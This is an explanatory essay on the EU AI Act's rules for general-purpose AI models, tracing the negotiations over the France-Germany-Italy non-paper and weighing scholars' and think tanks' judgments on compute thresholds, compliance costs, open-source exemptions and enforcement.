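# Did France win? How legal scholars and think tanks judge the EU's rules for general-purpose AI

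## What France, Germany and Italy asked for and what the Act says

The Artificial Intelligence Act is the European Union's general law on AI. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed it in April 2021. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, negotiated over it until December 2023 and adopted it in 2024. One chapter governs general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, which can do many different tasks and which other companies can build into many products. Three weeks before the negotiations ended, France, Germany and Italy asked for these models to be left to codes of conduct. The Act nevertheless sets binding duties for all such models. Legal scholars and think tanks have argued since then over whether those duties are too weak or too heavy. Most of them judge the legal text, and their judgments don't establish how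 much France influenced it.

### How general-purpose models came into the law

The Commission's 2021 proposal attached duties to uses of AI. Software that screens job applicants would face strict requirements, while a spam filter would face none. A model that can be built into thousands of products has no single use by which to classify it. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, pointed to this gap in a public consultation in August 2021, as its policy head Uuk (2026) recalls in *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters*. Governments took up the point before ChatGPT existed. In November 2021 Slovenia, which then held the Council's rotating presidency, suggested treating such systems separately. France went further when it held the presidency in the first half of 2022. That May, governments debated a French draft that defined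 such systems to include open-source software, as Agence Europe reported in *Artificial intelligence, French EU Council Presidency defines requirements for general purpose systems*.

The Council agreed its position unanimously on 6 December 2022. The position covered general-purpose systems, meaning finished software. *A new approach to regulating AI* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2022) explains that the Commission would decide later how the requirements for high-risk AI should apply to these systems. It would do so in an implementing act (a form of secondary legislation) based on an impact assessment.

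Parliament wanted the law itself to regulate the models. It adopted its position on 14 June 2023 by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* file. Article 28b of the European Parliament's position (2023) dealt with "foundation models", the usual term in 2023 for what the Act now calls general-purpose AI models. Before putting one on the market, a provider would have had to identify and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law. It would also have had to examine its training data for bias, test the model for safety and cybersecurity, run a quality management system, enter the model in an EU database and keep technical documentation for ten years. Providers of generative models would have had extra duties, including safeguards against illegal content. Uuk calls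 this regime tiered, but Article 28b did not divide models by size or power, so a start-up would have had the same safety duties as OpenAI, whether or not its model was open source.

The tiers came from Spain, which held the presidency in the second half of 2023 and had to reconcile the two positions in the trilogue, the closed negotiation between Parliament, Council and Commission. Its plan appears in a Council note of 17 October 2023, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023). Every foundation model would be subject to transparency duties, including a documented evaluation. The law would also single out "very capable" models, identified mainly by the computation used to train them. These would undergo regular checks by independent auditors and regular red-teaming (deliberate attempts to find a model's weaknesses) by outside testers vetted by a new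 AI Office. Further duties would apply to general-purpose systems "at scale", those with very many users.

### The three-country paper

Mistral AI, a Paris start-up founded in 2023, and Aleph Alpha, from Heidelberg, were building large language models, and their governments hoped they would compete with the American firms. Luca Bertuzzi, writing for the transatlantic think tank CEPA, reported that governments "led by France" feared heavy restrictions would keep both companies out of a strategic market. The law firm Taylor Wessing wrote in *AI Act at risk* (2023) that the three governments acted under pressure from their domestic AI companies.

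France and Germany were already objecting to model-level rules in the first half of November, as Agence Europe reported in *AI Act, co-legislators attempt to reach agreement on foundation models*. On 18 November, they and Italy circulated a joint informal paper, or "non-paper", called *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act*. Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI* called it a U-turn.

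The governments argued that the AI Act regulates applications of AI and not the technology as such, because the risks lie in the applications. They accepted rules for general-purpose AI systems but opposed what they called "un-tested norms" for foundation models. For these models they proposed codes of conduct, which could follow the principles that the G7 had defined in its Hiroshima process on AI.

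They called this "mandatory self-regulation". The mandatory part was the model card, a data sheet that the developer of each foundation model would have to draw up and make available. It would contain the information needed to understand how the model works, what it can do and what its limits are, such as the number of parameters, the intended use, and the results of bias studies and security red-teaming. A governance body could help write guidelines and check the cards, and companies could report a developer's breaches to it.

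No sanctions would apply at first. If developers repeatedly breached the transparency requirements and failed to correct themselves over an observation period, the EU could set up a sanctions system after a further impact assessment. The governments also opposed a two-tier approach to foundation models. They gave no reason, though tiers would seem to favour companies smaller than OpenAI.

### The regime in the Act

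The Act divides general-purpose AI models into two classes. Under Article 51, a model belongs to the stricter class, "with systemic risk", if it has high-impact capabilities or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps used to measure computation. The legal scholar Philipp Hacker has criticised this threshold, which the Commission can change as technology develops. *General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence (GPAI) Models and GPAI Models with Systemic Risk* (Smith, Stanley and colleagues, 2024) reported that the Commission then believed the threshold covered OpenAI's GPT-4 and possibly Google's Gemini.

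Under Article 52, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the condition, or of learning that it will. The provider may argue that the model poses no systemic risk despite meeting the condition, and the Commission may reject the argument. The Commission can also designate a model on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel, and it must publish a list of the models in this class.

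Article 53 contains the baseline duties, which fall on every provider:

- keep technical documentation of the model, including how the provider trained and tested it, and hand it to the AI Office or national authorities on request;
- give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limits and to meet their own duties;
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, which includes respecting the opt-outs of rights holders;
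- publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the training content.

Open-source models are exempt from the first two duties if their licence allows anyone to use, modify and distribute them, and if the provider publishes their weights (the numbers that training produces), their architecture and information on their use. The copyright policy and the public summary remain compulsory, and systemic-risk models get no exemption. Hogan Lovells' *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models* (2024) notes that Article 54 also requires providers from outside the EU to appoint a representative inside it.

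The safety duties are in Article 55, which applies only to providers of systemic-risk models. They must evaluate their models using state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, and assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level. They must also report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay and protect the models and their physical infrastructure against cyberattack.

The articles are short, and Article 56 leaves the detail to codes of practice, which the AI Office helps industry, academia and civil society draw up. Signing a code is voluntary. A provider may rely on a code to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised European standard exists. A provider that follows neither a code nor a standard must show the Commission that it complies by other adequate means. The Commission could have imposed common rules itself if no code had been ready by 2 August 2025 or if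 the code had proved inadequate.

Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its annual worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher, for breaking the rules intentionally or negligently. The same maximum applies to a provider that supplies misleading information or refuses access to a model for evaluation. When setting the fine, the Commission takes into account the provider's commitments under a code of practice.

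The duties on models have applied since 2 August 2025 and the power to fine since 2 August 2026, according to Article 113. Models on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, as Uuk notes. A 2026 amendment postponed the main requirements for high-risk uses of AI to December 2027 and August 2028. The three governments wanted a law on applications, but for now the duties on models apply and most of those on high-risk applications do not.

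### Demand by demand

| What the three governments asked for | What Parliament wanted | What the Act provides | Who came closer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No statutory norms for foundation models | Statutory duties for every foundation model | Statutory duties for every general-purpose AI model | Parliament |
| Codes of conduct in place of rules | Duties in the law, technical standards for the detail | Voluntary codes as one way to show compliance with the duties | Parliament on legal force, the three governments on method |
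| A model card for every model | Extensive documentation, quality management, registration | Documentation for authorities and downstream companies, with an open-source exemption | In between |
| Test results on the card, no duty to reduce risks | Risk reduction for every model | Risk reduction for systemic-risk models only | The three governments for most models, Parliament for the most powerful |
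| No two-tier approach | The same safety duties whatever the model's size | Two classes, with a presumption at 10^25 FLOP | Neither |
| No sanctions at first | Duties binding before a model reaches the market | Fines of up to 3% of turnover or 15 million euros, a year after the duties | Parliament |

The three governments lost on statutory duties, tiers and sanctions. Parliament had not asked for tiers based on power either, but Spain's plan for them prevailed. Losing on tiers probably did Mistral and Aleph Alpha more good than harm. Parliament's text would have required each company to assess and reduce the risks of every model it released. The Act confines the safety duties to the upper tier, and a company whose models stay below it must produce documentation, a copyright policy and a summary of its training content.

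The Act's sanctions slightly resemble what the three countries asked for, because providers had binding duties for a year before they could be fined. But the law fixed the date when fines would begin from the start, while the paper would have allowed sanctions only after repeated breaches and a new impact assessment, which could have taken years or never happened.

The three governments' list does not include the open-source exemption, though it was clearly useful to Mistral, which had released its first model under an open licence in September 2023. According to Agence Europe, Spain was still proposing to abolish exemptions for open-source models in the first half of November. By 7 December the negotiators had a provisional text that largely exempted these models, as Open Future reported in *Final compromise language on GPAI systems and open source emerges* (2023). It is not clear who asked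 for the change.

### Why the result is hard to credit to France

The decisive bargaining took place behind closed doors. Agence Europe's *After more than 32 hours of discussions* reports that negotiators provisionally agreed on foundation models in a first session of 22 hours on 6 and 7 December. The result was close to the Commission's proposed compromise between Spain's tiers and the wishes of the three governments. Codes would complement the rules without replacing them. Taylor Wessing had judged that compromise weaker overall than what came before. This suggests that the resistance had some effect, but it does not show which clauses changed because of it, or at whose insistence.

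Ten days after the three-country paper, Spain sent the other governments a new text in a Council note of 28 November 2023, under the same title as the October one. It describes its own provisions as "only very limited obligations". The list of providers' duties no longer includes outside red-teaming or independent audits, codes of practice now cover the whole regime, and a footnote calls for a mention of model cards. Coming so soon after the paper, these changes are the best documentary evidence that the three governments influenced the text, though that evidence is limited.

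Some changes after the November draft made the rules stricter and others made them lighter. The draft set the compute threshold at 10^26 FLOP, and the final Act lowered it to 10^25, which brings more models into the strict class. France is unlikely to have wanted this. But the draft also required every provider to evaluate its model, while the Act requires this only for systemic-risk models. The Act also dropped a rule that would have automatically put a model with 10,000 registered business users in the EU into the strict class, regardless of its training.

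Codes are the one instrument that the Act and the paper plainly share, and Spain had proposed one a month before the three governments wrote. Its October plan included a voluntary code of conduct for providers of very capable models, which supplemented binding duties, as codes do in the Act.

Germany and Italy signed alongside France, and Germany had a company of its own to protect. A blocking minority in the Council normally needs at least four states, so even the three together were one short of being able to stop the text. France had not always held this view. Eighteen months earlier, during its Council presidency, it had drafted requirements for general-purpose AI.

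In October 2023, Google circulated a lobbying paper to similar effect. *Considerations regarding a tiered approach for foundation models and general purpose AI* warned against a multi-tier framework, wanted regulation confined to high-risk applications, and proposed a code of practice for developers of the most advanced models. The three governments took similar positions a few weeks later. Google also asked the negotiators to reject the tier for systems "at scale" and objected to compulsory testing by outsiders, and neither is in the final Act. The Act does use a compute threshold, although Google considered such thresholds a poor measure of risk. The overlap does not prove that the governments copied Google, since opponents of the Spanish plan could reach the same objections independently. But several of the softer passages in the Act match Google's requests at least as closely as they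 match France's. The removal of outside testing and of the "at scale" tier matches Google's more closely, because the three-country paper mentions neither.

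## The case that the duties are too weak

Two days after the deal of 8 December 2023, Philipp Hacker, professor of law and ethics at the European University Viadrina, published *Statement on the AI Act Trilogue Results* (2023). He welcomed the deal overall and thought it sensibly balanced innovation and protection in many respects. His main complaint concerned foundation models. He called the minimum standards for all of them "extremely toothless" because they cover only transparency and copyright. He found the duties for systemic-risk models "fairly comprehensive and good" but thought they would apply to too few models.

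The Act requires only providers of systemic-risk models to secure their models and test them against attack. Hacker wanted both duties for every provider. He argued that a badly secured model can open a back door into the products built on it, and that even a smaller model might help someone write malware or prepare a chemical or biological attack. He also wanted every provider to run a compliance system against illegal output such as hate speech, which he thought feasible for Mistral and Aleph Alpha. He proposed giving vetted researchers a right of access to the models, based on the EU's Digital Services Act for online platforms, so that outsiders could check a company's test results. He also asked for outside testers for systemic-risk models, as Spain had in October, because the Act lets providers do their own red-teaming.

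Hacker's most drastic proposal was to ban the open release of models trained with about 10^23 FLOP or more, because anyone who can download a model can remove its safety layers. Companies would offer such models only through hosted access. Three days later, after Mistral had openly released its model Mixtral, he wrote on Verfassungsblog (2023), a constitutional law blog, that the risks of opening powerful models "arguably outweigh the benefits". In 2025 the Commission chose the same 10^23 FLOP as the threshold for counting a model that generates text, images or video as general-purpose, according to the technology news site The Stack. Hacker's ban would therefore have covered nearly every open model that the Act regulates.

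He soon softened the proposal. In further comments of 23 January 2024, he said one "may even consider" restricting the open-sourcing of strong models. Overall, he judged the Act better than no Act.

Hacker supported codes of practice, the instrument that the three governments had wanted. In December he called the Commission's power to approve them "an excellent development", because industry experts could then spell out vague legal terms and companies would have a safe way to comply. But he objected to codes with no law behind them, and considered self-regulation of foundation models "inefficient and dangerous".

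### Fixing a fault once or a thousand times

"Inefficient" refers to an argument from the economic analysis of law that a duty should fall on whoever can prevent a harm most cheaply, the "least-cost avoider". Suppose a model readily helps its users write malware, and a thousand companies build products on it. The provider can correct the model once, or each company can build its own filter, and some will do it badly. Hacker argued that if the law exempts the provider, the burden shifts to the companies downstream.

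Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute makes a similar point in *Limitations and Loopholes in the EU AI Act and AI Liability Directives* (2024). She compares the Act's approach to telling households that there is lead in the village well and leaving them to install filters.

Some risks lie in the applications, as the three governments argued. A hospital that uses a model to rank job applicants can test for unfair rankings more easily than a provider that knows nothing about the hospital. But weak security and a tendency to help with malware are in the model before anyone applies it, and Hacker's cybersecurity and red-teaming duties address those faults. On these two duties, his case is stronger than the governments', provided that the duties don't cost the provider too much.

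### What compliance would cost

Hacker put the cost at roughly 1% of total development costs for a model of 10^24 FLOP, and concluded that every company could afford it, including Mistral and Aleph Alpha. He took the figure from The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023), a memo that the non-profit published shortly before the final negotiations. It priced Article 28b of Parliament's position, the strictest text on the table. For a model of 10^24 FLOP, it estimated:

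- €362,500 for internal evaluations, which would occupy five extra staff for three months at San Francisco salaries;
- €101,162 for an external evaluation by experts at $3,000 a day, with a one-in-ten chance of having to repeat it;
- €360,000 for technical documentation and a quality management system, based on the Commission's 2021 estimates for high-risk AI.

These add up to about €824,000, which the memo put at 1.34% of an investment of €60.7 million per model. The share falls to 0.42% at 10^25 FLOP and 0.07% at 10^26, because the investment grows much faster than the cost of compliance.

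The investment figure is the weak part. About €41 million of it is a year's staff costs, which The Future Society estimated by halving OpenAI's reported staff spending for 2022. It used the same amount for models of every size, although a start-up would spend far less. Without staff costs, the investment is €19.3 million, and compliance comes to about 4% of it. The Future Society also assumes that the developer buys its chips, and it counts their full price towards one model, although the developer can reuse them for the next. On the other hand, it estimates that San Francisco salaries are two to three times European ones, so a European company would also pay less for its evaluations.

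The estimate also doesn't go below 10^24 FLOP, and the memo's list of companies with models above that level included no European ones. Fixed costs are proportionally higher for smaller models. By the memo's method, the hardware and energy for a model of 10^23 FLOP would cost about €1.9 million, while documentation and quality management would still cost €360,000. The estimate leaves out the compliance system against illegal output that Hacker wanted.

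The Future Society called its calculations "back-of-the-envelope", and it was arguing for stricter rules than those under negotiation. Still, its absolute figures are more useful than its percentages. Less than a million euros per model is a lot for a small laboratory, but probably not for a company trying to compete with OpenAI. The Act's baseline duties should cost less, since they don't include the risk evaluations that make up more than half the total.

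### Mostly disclosure

A count by researchers at Stanford University supports Hacker's description of the baseline duties. In August 2024, as the Act entered into force, Bommasani, Hau and colleagues sorted its requirements for general-purpose models by what the provider must do and who receives the information (*Foundation Models under the EU AI Act*). They counted 25 requirements, most of which are disclosures to public authorities or to companies that build on the model. In most cases both get the same information. The public gets only one disclosure, the summary of training content. Below the systemic-risk tier, the only duty beyond disclosure concerns copyright.

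Bommasani and colleagues at Stanford had made their own proposal during the negotiations, and they judged the Act partly by what it left out of that proposal. Like Hacker, they criticized the lack of access for independent researchers. They also wanted people other than the developer, such as users, to be able to report harmful incidents. Parliament's position had put more emphasis than the Act on informing the public. But the Stanford group found the Act's fines stricter than those Parliament had proposed, which had a maximum of 2% of turnover or €10 million.

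Wachter thinks more disclosure would not be enough. Providers have to document how their models perform, but the Act doesn't define acceptable performance, so a provider below the systemic-risk tier could document poor results and still comply.

Wachter also blames the three governments, which Hacker's statement does not. She writes that lobbying by Mistral and Aleph Alpha heavily motivated their resistance, which weakened the rules. Corporate Europe Observatory (2024), which campaigns against corporate lobbying, also says the two companies "tipped the scales", and points to their privileged access to the French and German governments.

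Access doesn't show what the negotiators changed, and Wachter's evidence on that point is thin. She cites a news article published on 4 December 2023, four days before the deal. She attributes weaknesses in the text to the resistance, including the division into two tiers, but Spain had proposed tiers in October and the three governments opposed them. Her criticism of the text doesn't depend on this account of its origins.

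### Which models the threshold catches

Hacker wanted the Commission to lower the compute threshold from 10^25 to 10^24 FLOP, which by his reckoning would have added GPT-3.5, Claude and Bard to the strict class. A common rule of thumb shows how far apart the two lines are:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the numbers that a model learns in training, and tokens are the words or parts of words in its training text. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10^11 × 10^13, or 6 × 10^24 FLOP. That is below the Act's threshold but six times Hacker's. The developer would have to train the same model on about 17 trillion tokens to cross the Act's threshold.

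Meta's Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters is a real model of about this size. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computation behind AI models, puts it at 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Epoch's list of models above 10^25 FLOP, whose newest entries date from mid-2025, has 33 entries, and it could not rule out another 22. The number has risen quickly:

| Date | Models above 10^25 FLOP | Source |
|---|---|---|
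| December 2023 | 2 | The Future Society |
| August 2024 | 8 | Bommasani and colleagues, from Epoch AI's estimates |
| March 2025 | about 25 | Epoch AI, as cited by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute |
| Mid-2025 | 33, and possibly 22 more | Epoch AI |

The current total is certainly higher. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, forecasts a total of 103 to 306 by the end of 2028.

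Hacker was right in 2023 that the Act's threshold, 10^25 floating-point operations of training compute, covered almost no models. His objection to the number is much weaker now, because companies have trained ever larger models and the threshold has not changed. Epoch estimates that Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.0 Ultra, successors of two models he wanted to include, are both above it.

Epoch AI's estimates also put Mistral above the threshold, at 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP for Mistral Large and 2.1 × 10^25 for Mistral Large 2. Epoch labels both estimates as low-precision, and a small overestimate would mean that Mistral Large is below the threshold. Both models were on the market before August 2025, so Mistral has until August 2027 to bring them into compliance. It may also argue that they pose no systemic risk.

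This makes it hard to see the threshold as a favour to Mistral. In December 2023, eight models fell between Hacker's threshold and the Act's higher one. According to The Future Society, they belonged to Anthropic, Baidu, Google, Inflection, Microsoft and OpenAI. The higher threshold spared those companies at first. By August 2024, the Stanford group already listed Mistral Large among the models above the Act's threshold.

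The objection to measuring computation at all has held up better. Wachter calls computation "unworkable" as a proxy for danger or capability. Bias, misinformation and harmful output occur in models of every size, and she cites a report of racist and sexist output from Aleph Alpha's model, which was below the threshold. Developers also keep getting more capability from less computation, and the threshold gives them a reason to stay just below it. Epoch's list offers some support. It includes OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3, but Epoch thinks smaller versions, such as o3-mini, are probably below 10^25.

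Hacker has since moved closer to this view. In *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2025) argue that the Act is wrong to tie systemic risk to the capabilities of the most advanced models. In finance, the term describes failures that spread because institutions depend on one another. By that standard, a modest model embedded in critical infrastructure may be a greater systemic risk than a huge one that few organisations use. They think the Digital Services Act handles this better because it imposes its strictest duties on platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

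A criterion based on reach also fits the least-cost-avoider argument better than a lower compute threshold. A fault in a model that a thousand companies use needs a thousand repairs, however much computation went into training the model. The November 2023 draft had such a criterion, based on registered business users. In the final Act, the number of business users is only one of the factors the Commission may consider when it designates a model.

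### France asks for a new threshold

In a document of 20 January 2025, the French government also asked the Commission to update the threshold, along with the criteria and indicators for classifying systemic-risk models, before the duties began to apply on 2 August that year. Bertuzzi and Comte (2025), who obtained the document, report no new figure for the threshold in *EU threshold for AI models with 'systemic risk' needs reviewing, France urges*.

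France probably wanted a higher threshold. It made the request in its contribution to a package for simplifying EU law, and the same document called for more support for European AI start-ups. Returning to the 10^26 FLOP threshold of the November 2023 draft would take both Mistral models out of the presumption. On Epoch AI's list, only xAI's Grok-3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 have estimates above that figure. Other developers might not stay below it for long, since Epoch AI projects around 30 models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027.

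The Commission can change the threshold without a new law, but it did not do so by the date France had named. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) describes an internal list from that February, on which the Commission ranked a review of the compute threshold above the criteria for systemic risk. Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reports that in April, more than a year after France's request, the Commission still had not committed to an update, although experts and several governments had urged one.

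### Hacker's smaller demands

By November 2025 Hacker was asking for much less than he had two years earlier. Hacker, Kilian and Costas (2025) considered a larger change to the rules for general-purpose models "unlikely at this stage" and proposed fixes to the existing regime. They wrote their study, *"Simplifying" European AI Regulation*, for the Bertelsmann Stiftung with support from the German AI Association, and drew on 15 interviews and a workshop with companies and civil society organisations.

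The authors would keep the exemption from documentation duties for open-source models from small and medium-sized companies and end it for larger ones. A company that builds a high-risk product on an open model needs information about that model to meet its own legal duties, and a large developer can easily supply it. The authors would also require large developers to disclose the energy used in training. In December 2023, Hacker had wanted to stop large developers from releasing powerful open models at all.

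Hacker and colleagues would also split the code of practice into separate codes for transparency, copyright and safety, so that the Commission could update the safety rules more often. They want the Act to specify when a company that adapts someone else's model takes on a provider's duties. The Commission has issued guidelines on this, but they don't bind the courts, so a company deciding whether to invest in an adapted model can't fully rely on them.

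## The case that the duties are a real constraint, and doubts about their design

Hacker compared the December 2023 deal with the rules he would have liked, but it looked much stricter when compared with what France, Germany and Italy had asked for. Agence Europe judged that Parliament's approach "seems to have prevailed" despite pressure from the three countries. In the same article, it judged that the governments had the upper hand on policing and national security.

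The trade association DIGITALEUROPE read the outcome the same way. In *A milestone agreement, but at what cost?* (2023), its director general said it had wanted a law on the uses of AI and "not the technology itself", but the rules for foundation models, added late, had "turned this on its head". The three governments had made the same argument, and DIGITALEUROPE thought its side had lost. A lobby has reason to exaggerate its losses, but Fox (2023), an analyst at the Berlin AI-risk think tank KIRA, agreed on the main point while welcoming the result. In *Base model regulation in the AI Act*, Fox wrote that developers would face binding rules instead of "a mere voluntary commitment", though with gaps.

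These verdicts hold for the choice between rules and codes, but less well for the safety duties, which Parliament wanted for every model and got only for the most powerful ones.

### What the Ada Lovelace Institute settled for

On 30 January 2024, the Ada Lovelace Institute (2024) called the final text a "workable, pragmatic compromise" and the "first serious attempt" to mitigate the risks of general-purpose models. It argued that such a model can become a single point of failure as more people rely on it. It said that blocking the Act or delaying it until 2025 would take the EU "back to square one" and help the biggest companies speed up development without safeguards.

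The Ada Lovelace Institute was urging governments and Parliament to approve the Act, so it had little reason to dwell on the defects. Its earlier demands are a better guide to what it gave up. *An EU AI Act that works for people and society* (2023), its briefing for the negotiators, called for all of Parliament's Article 28b and much more.

| What the institute asked for | What the Act provides | Result |
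|---|---|---|
| Article 28b in full, for every foundation model | Risk assessment and mitigation for systemic-risk models only | Mostly lost |
| Independent assessment of every model before release | Providers may test their own models | Lost |
| Staged release, with limits on use and copying until regulators understand the risks | No staged release; the Commission can restrict a model later | Lost |
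| Access for vetted researchers | No such right | Lost |
| A yearly review of any threshold | The Commission may change the threshold but has no yearly deadline | Lost |
| No open-source exemption, unless the AI Office finds a public benefit | Exemption from the documentation duties below the systemic-risk tier | Won for the most powerful models only |
| Notice to regulators when a large training run begins, with test results | Notice within two weeks of a model meeting the condition for systemic risk, or of the provider learning that it will | Partly won |
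| A channel for users to report serious risks to the provider | A right to complain to a national authority | Partly won |
| A central AI Office, with a levy on large developers to fund it | An AI Office inside the Commission, without a levy | Partly won |
| Power to impose further duties on the most capable models | Article 55, and the Commission's power to designate models | Largely won |
| No escape from responsibility through a legal disclaimer | Model duties that a disclaimer cannot remove | Won |

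Most of the outright losses concern checks by someone other than the developer. The institute had called third-party audits one of the key ways to reduce risk. It cited research showing that assessments are of lower quality when companies do them themselves or hire the auditors. It also argued that an independent audit would reassure the thousands of businesses that build on a model. Spain had dropped its own plan for outside checks in November 2023.

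The institute had also been open to a stricter tier, but as an addition to Article 28b rather than a replacement for most of it.

A binding law and a regulator for the largest models remained, and in January 2024 the likely alternative was to have neither, which makes the institute's support easier to understand. Its warning about the biggest companies would be wrong if compliance costs fell mainly on their smaller rivals, but The Future Society's cost estimate suggests that this is not a serious problem for companies near the frontier. The institute also made its approval conditional on proper implementation, and its statement does not mention France.

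### Duties that depend on the regulator

In *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act*, Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter (2024) of the University of Groningen describe the Act as a shift from "reactive" to "proactive" governance. They mean that elected legislators set definitions and binding limits in advance, so that a few powerful companies do not decide alone how the technology enters the market. This description fits the general-purpose chapter less well than the rest of the Act because, as they write, ChatGPT's popularity surprised the legislators, who then had to reach a compromise in very little time.

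They find the final requirements "somewhat relaxed" compared with Parliament's, and put this down to a more industry-friendly approach among the member states. They list France, Germany, Italy and Spain as governments that challenged Parliament's position. Spain's inclusion is odd, since its October plan put binding duties on every foundation model. They also report rumours, without offering evidence, that the open-source exemption was partly a favour to European companies such as Mistral. They think many open-source developers already keep the kind of documentation the Act requires, which would make the exemption less valuable than it looks.

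They worry mainly about how much the chapter leaves to officials. They find the criteria for systemic risk vague and the compute threshold "overly precise". They suspect that legislators stopped working on the technical details and just gave the Commission the means to start investigating the biggest models. Officials would then settle questions that elected politicians had left open. They recall the phase-out of incandescent light bulbs between 2009 and 2013, when the Commission filled in the details of a broad law and faced a public backlash.

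Central enforcement does have the advantage that a company cannot choose a lenient national regulator, because the Commission supervises general-purpose models under the AI Act. Under the EU's data protection law, by contrast, the Irish authority supervises many American technology companies because they have their European subsidiaries in Ireland, and critics have accused it of excessive caution.

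But the Commission needs people to do the work, and in 2024 some people doubted that the AI Office could find enough experts. The Ada Lovelace Institute had wanted funding on the scale of aviation or nuclear safety regulators. Britain's civil aviation regulator has more than 1,000 staff and its nuclear regulator about 700.

Gstrein and colleagues' case for a "proactive" law would fail if the Commission let the rules fall behind the technology. The Commission had not committed to a new compute threshold by April 2026, which already counts against their case. The lack of fines before August 2026 is not evidence against it, because the Commission could not fine providers until then.

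### A safety law for products without a fixed purpose

In *The European Union AI Act*, an analysis for the Brussels economic think tank Bruegel, Martens (2024) argues that product-safety law works for things with a single purpose but struggles with AI models, which have an almost infinite number. The Act's general obligation to avoid harm to fundamental rights is meant to get around this problem. Martens cites Kai Zenner, a parliamentary adviser who worked on the Act, for the view that this mixture of product-safety law and fundamental-rights obligations does not suit AI models.

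Martens starts from much the same difficulty as the three governments but does not share their conclusion that the law should regulate only applications. He complains that too many models escape the stricter duties. Smaller models can be as versatile as large ones and usually give less accurate answers, so they are not necessarily safer. With open models, responsibility passes to the companies that adapt them, and compliance becomes harder to trace with every layer of adaptation. He also doubts that anyone can assess systemic risk one model at a time, because models increasingly work together with other software.

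Some of his details are wrong. He writes that the Act exempts open models from testing, but it requires no testing of any model below the systemic-risk tier, open or closed. He also says that no available model had reached the compute threshold, though he puts GPT-4 at twice that level in an endnote.

The governments' alternative was to leave all responsibility with whoever turns a model into a product. Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche (2025) describe a problem with this in *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality*, a paper for the Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), a think tank whose members include regulators and companies. Product makers said they could not answer for risks that came from the model, while model developers said that risks arose only in the product. Legislators did not want each side to blame the other. They also believed that some risks belonged to the model whatever its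 use, and feared that a single model might face several conflicting sets of rules.

This account does not mention France and offers little documentation, but it plausibly explains why a law on applications alone did not satisfy the negotiators. Meyers and colleagues do approve of how the Act states principles and lets companies work out the details with regulators, which is close to what the three governments wanted from codes.

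Martens's objection to product-safety law applies most strongly to Parliament's text, which would have required every provider to foresee risks across all possible uses. The narrowing that Hacker regretted therefore made the duties easier to carry out.

### What holds European developers back

Martens fears that strict rules for large models will confine small developers to smaller models, below the threshold and far from the frontier. He mentions Mistral only as an example of a start-up that needs a large company's computing power, and he doesn't discuss the French government. The example partly undermines his argument, because Mistral introduced Mistral Large as part of the Microsoft partnership he cites, and Epoch AI roughly estimates that this model is just above the threshold. If that estimate is right, a European start-up had built a model above the threshold before the duties applied.

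Lack of capital seems to be a bigger obstacle for European companies than the Act. Gstrein and colleagues argue that these companies worry more about access to capital than about the Act, citing a white paper by the consultancy Copenhagen Economics. *Generative AI and foundation models in the EU* (Balland, Grabova and colleagues, 2025), a study by researchers at the Brussels think tank CEPS, puts insufficient investment first among the EU's weaknesses. American companies receive more than 80% of the world's funding for generative AI.

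The CEPS researchers also list high regulatory burdens and suggest considering a delay to some of the Act's provisions until technical standards exist. On the general-purpose rules, they want the European Economic and Social Committee, the EU advisory body that commissioned the study, to support flexible tools such as the code of practice. They also ask for a legal definition of open-source software, to make the Act's exceptions clearer. Their recommendations do not assess the systemic-risk duties or support either side of the argument over strictness. Bruegel's later paper *The European Union needs more than the digital omnibus* (2026) also looks beyond compliance costs. It argues that the Commission's simplification proposals of November 2025 will not be enough to make European digital services competitive.

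The copyright policy may be the baseline duty that costs small developers most. Balland and colleagues attribute EU developers' lack of training data partly to strong copyright and privacy protection. Martens points out that big technology companies can afford to pay news publishers for licences, while start-ups are waiting for the courts to clarify the law. These limits come from legislation older than the Act. But every provider must now have a policy for respecting EU copyright, and the estimates of compliance costs for documentation and testing do not include the price of licensed data.

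### Whether to count computation or users

Meyers and colleagues mainly criticize the compute thresholds. They argue from technological neutrality, the principle that a law should regulate what a technology does rather than how it does it. The Act's definition of an AI system meets this standard, but its threshold of 10^25 FLOP does not. The threshold also has considerable legal force, because a provider above it can expect to argue its way out of the strict class only "exceptionally".

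They acknowledge the reasons for using training computation as the measure. More of it has generally produced more capable models, developers can measure it early, and outsiders can verify it. Having a numerical threshold also let the Commission start work without long arguments over what counts as a high-impact capability. But the threshold encourages companies and officials to spend their effort counting operations, and companies can game it.

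The compute threshold also misses some of the ways developers now improve models. In distillation, a large model is used to train a smaller one to achieve similar results with far less computation. The smaller model may inherit the larger one's risks while staying below the threshold. The Commission's guidelines treat the smaller model as part of the original when the original developer does the distilling, but not when another company does. Two similar models could therefore fall into different classes because of who made them, and providers below the systemic-risk tier have no duty to report serious incidents after release.

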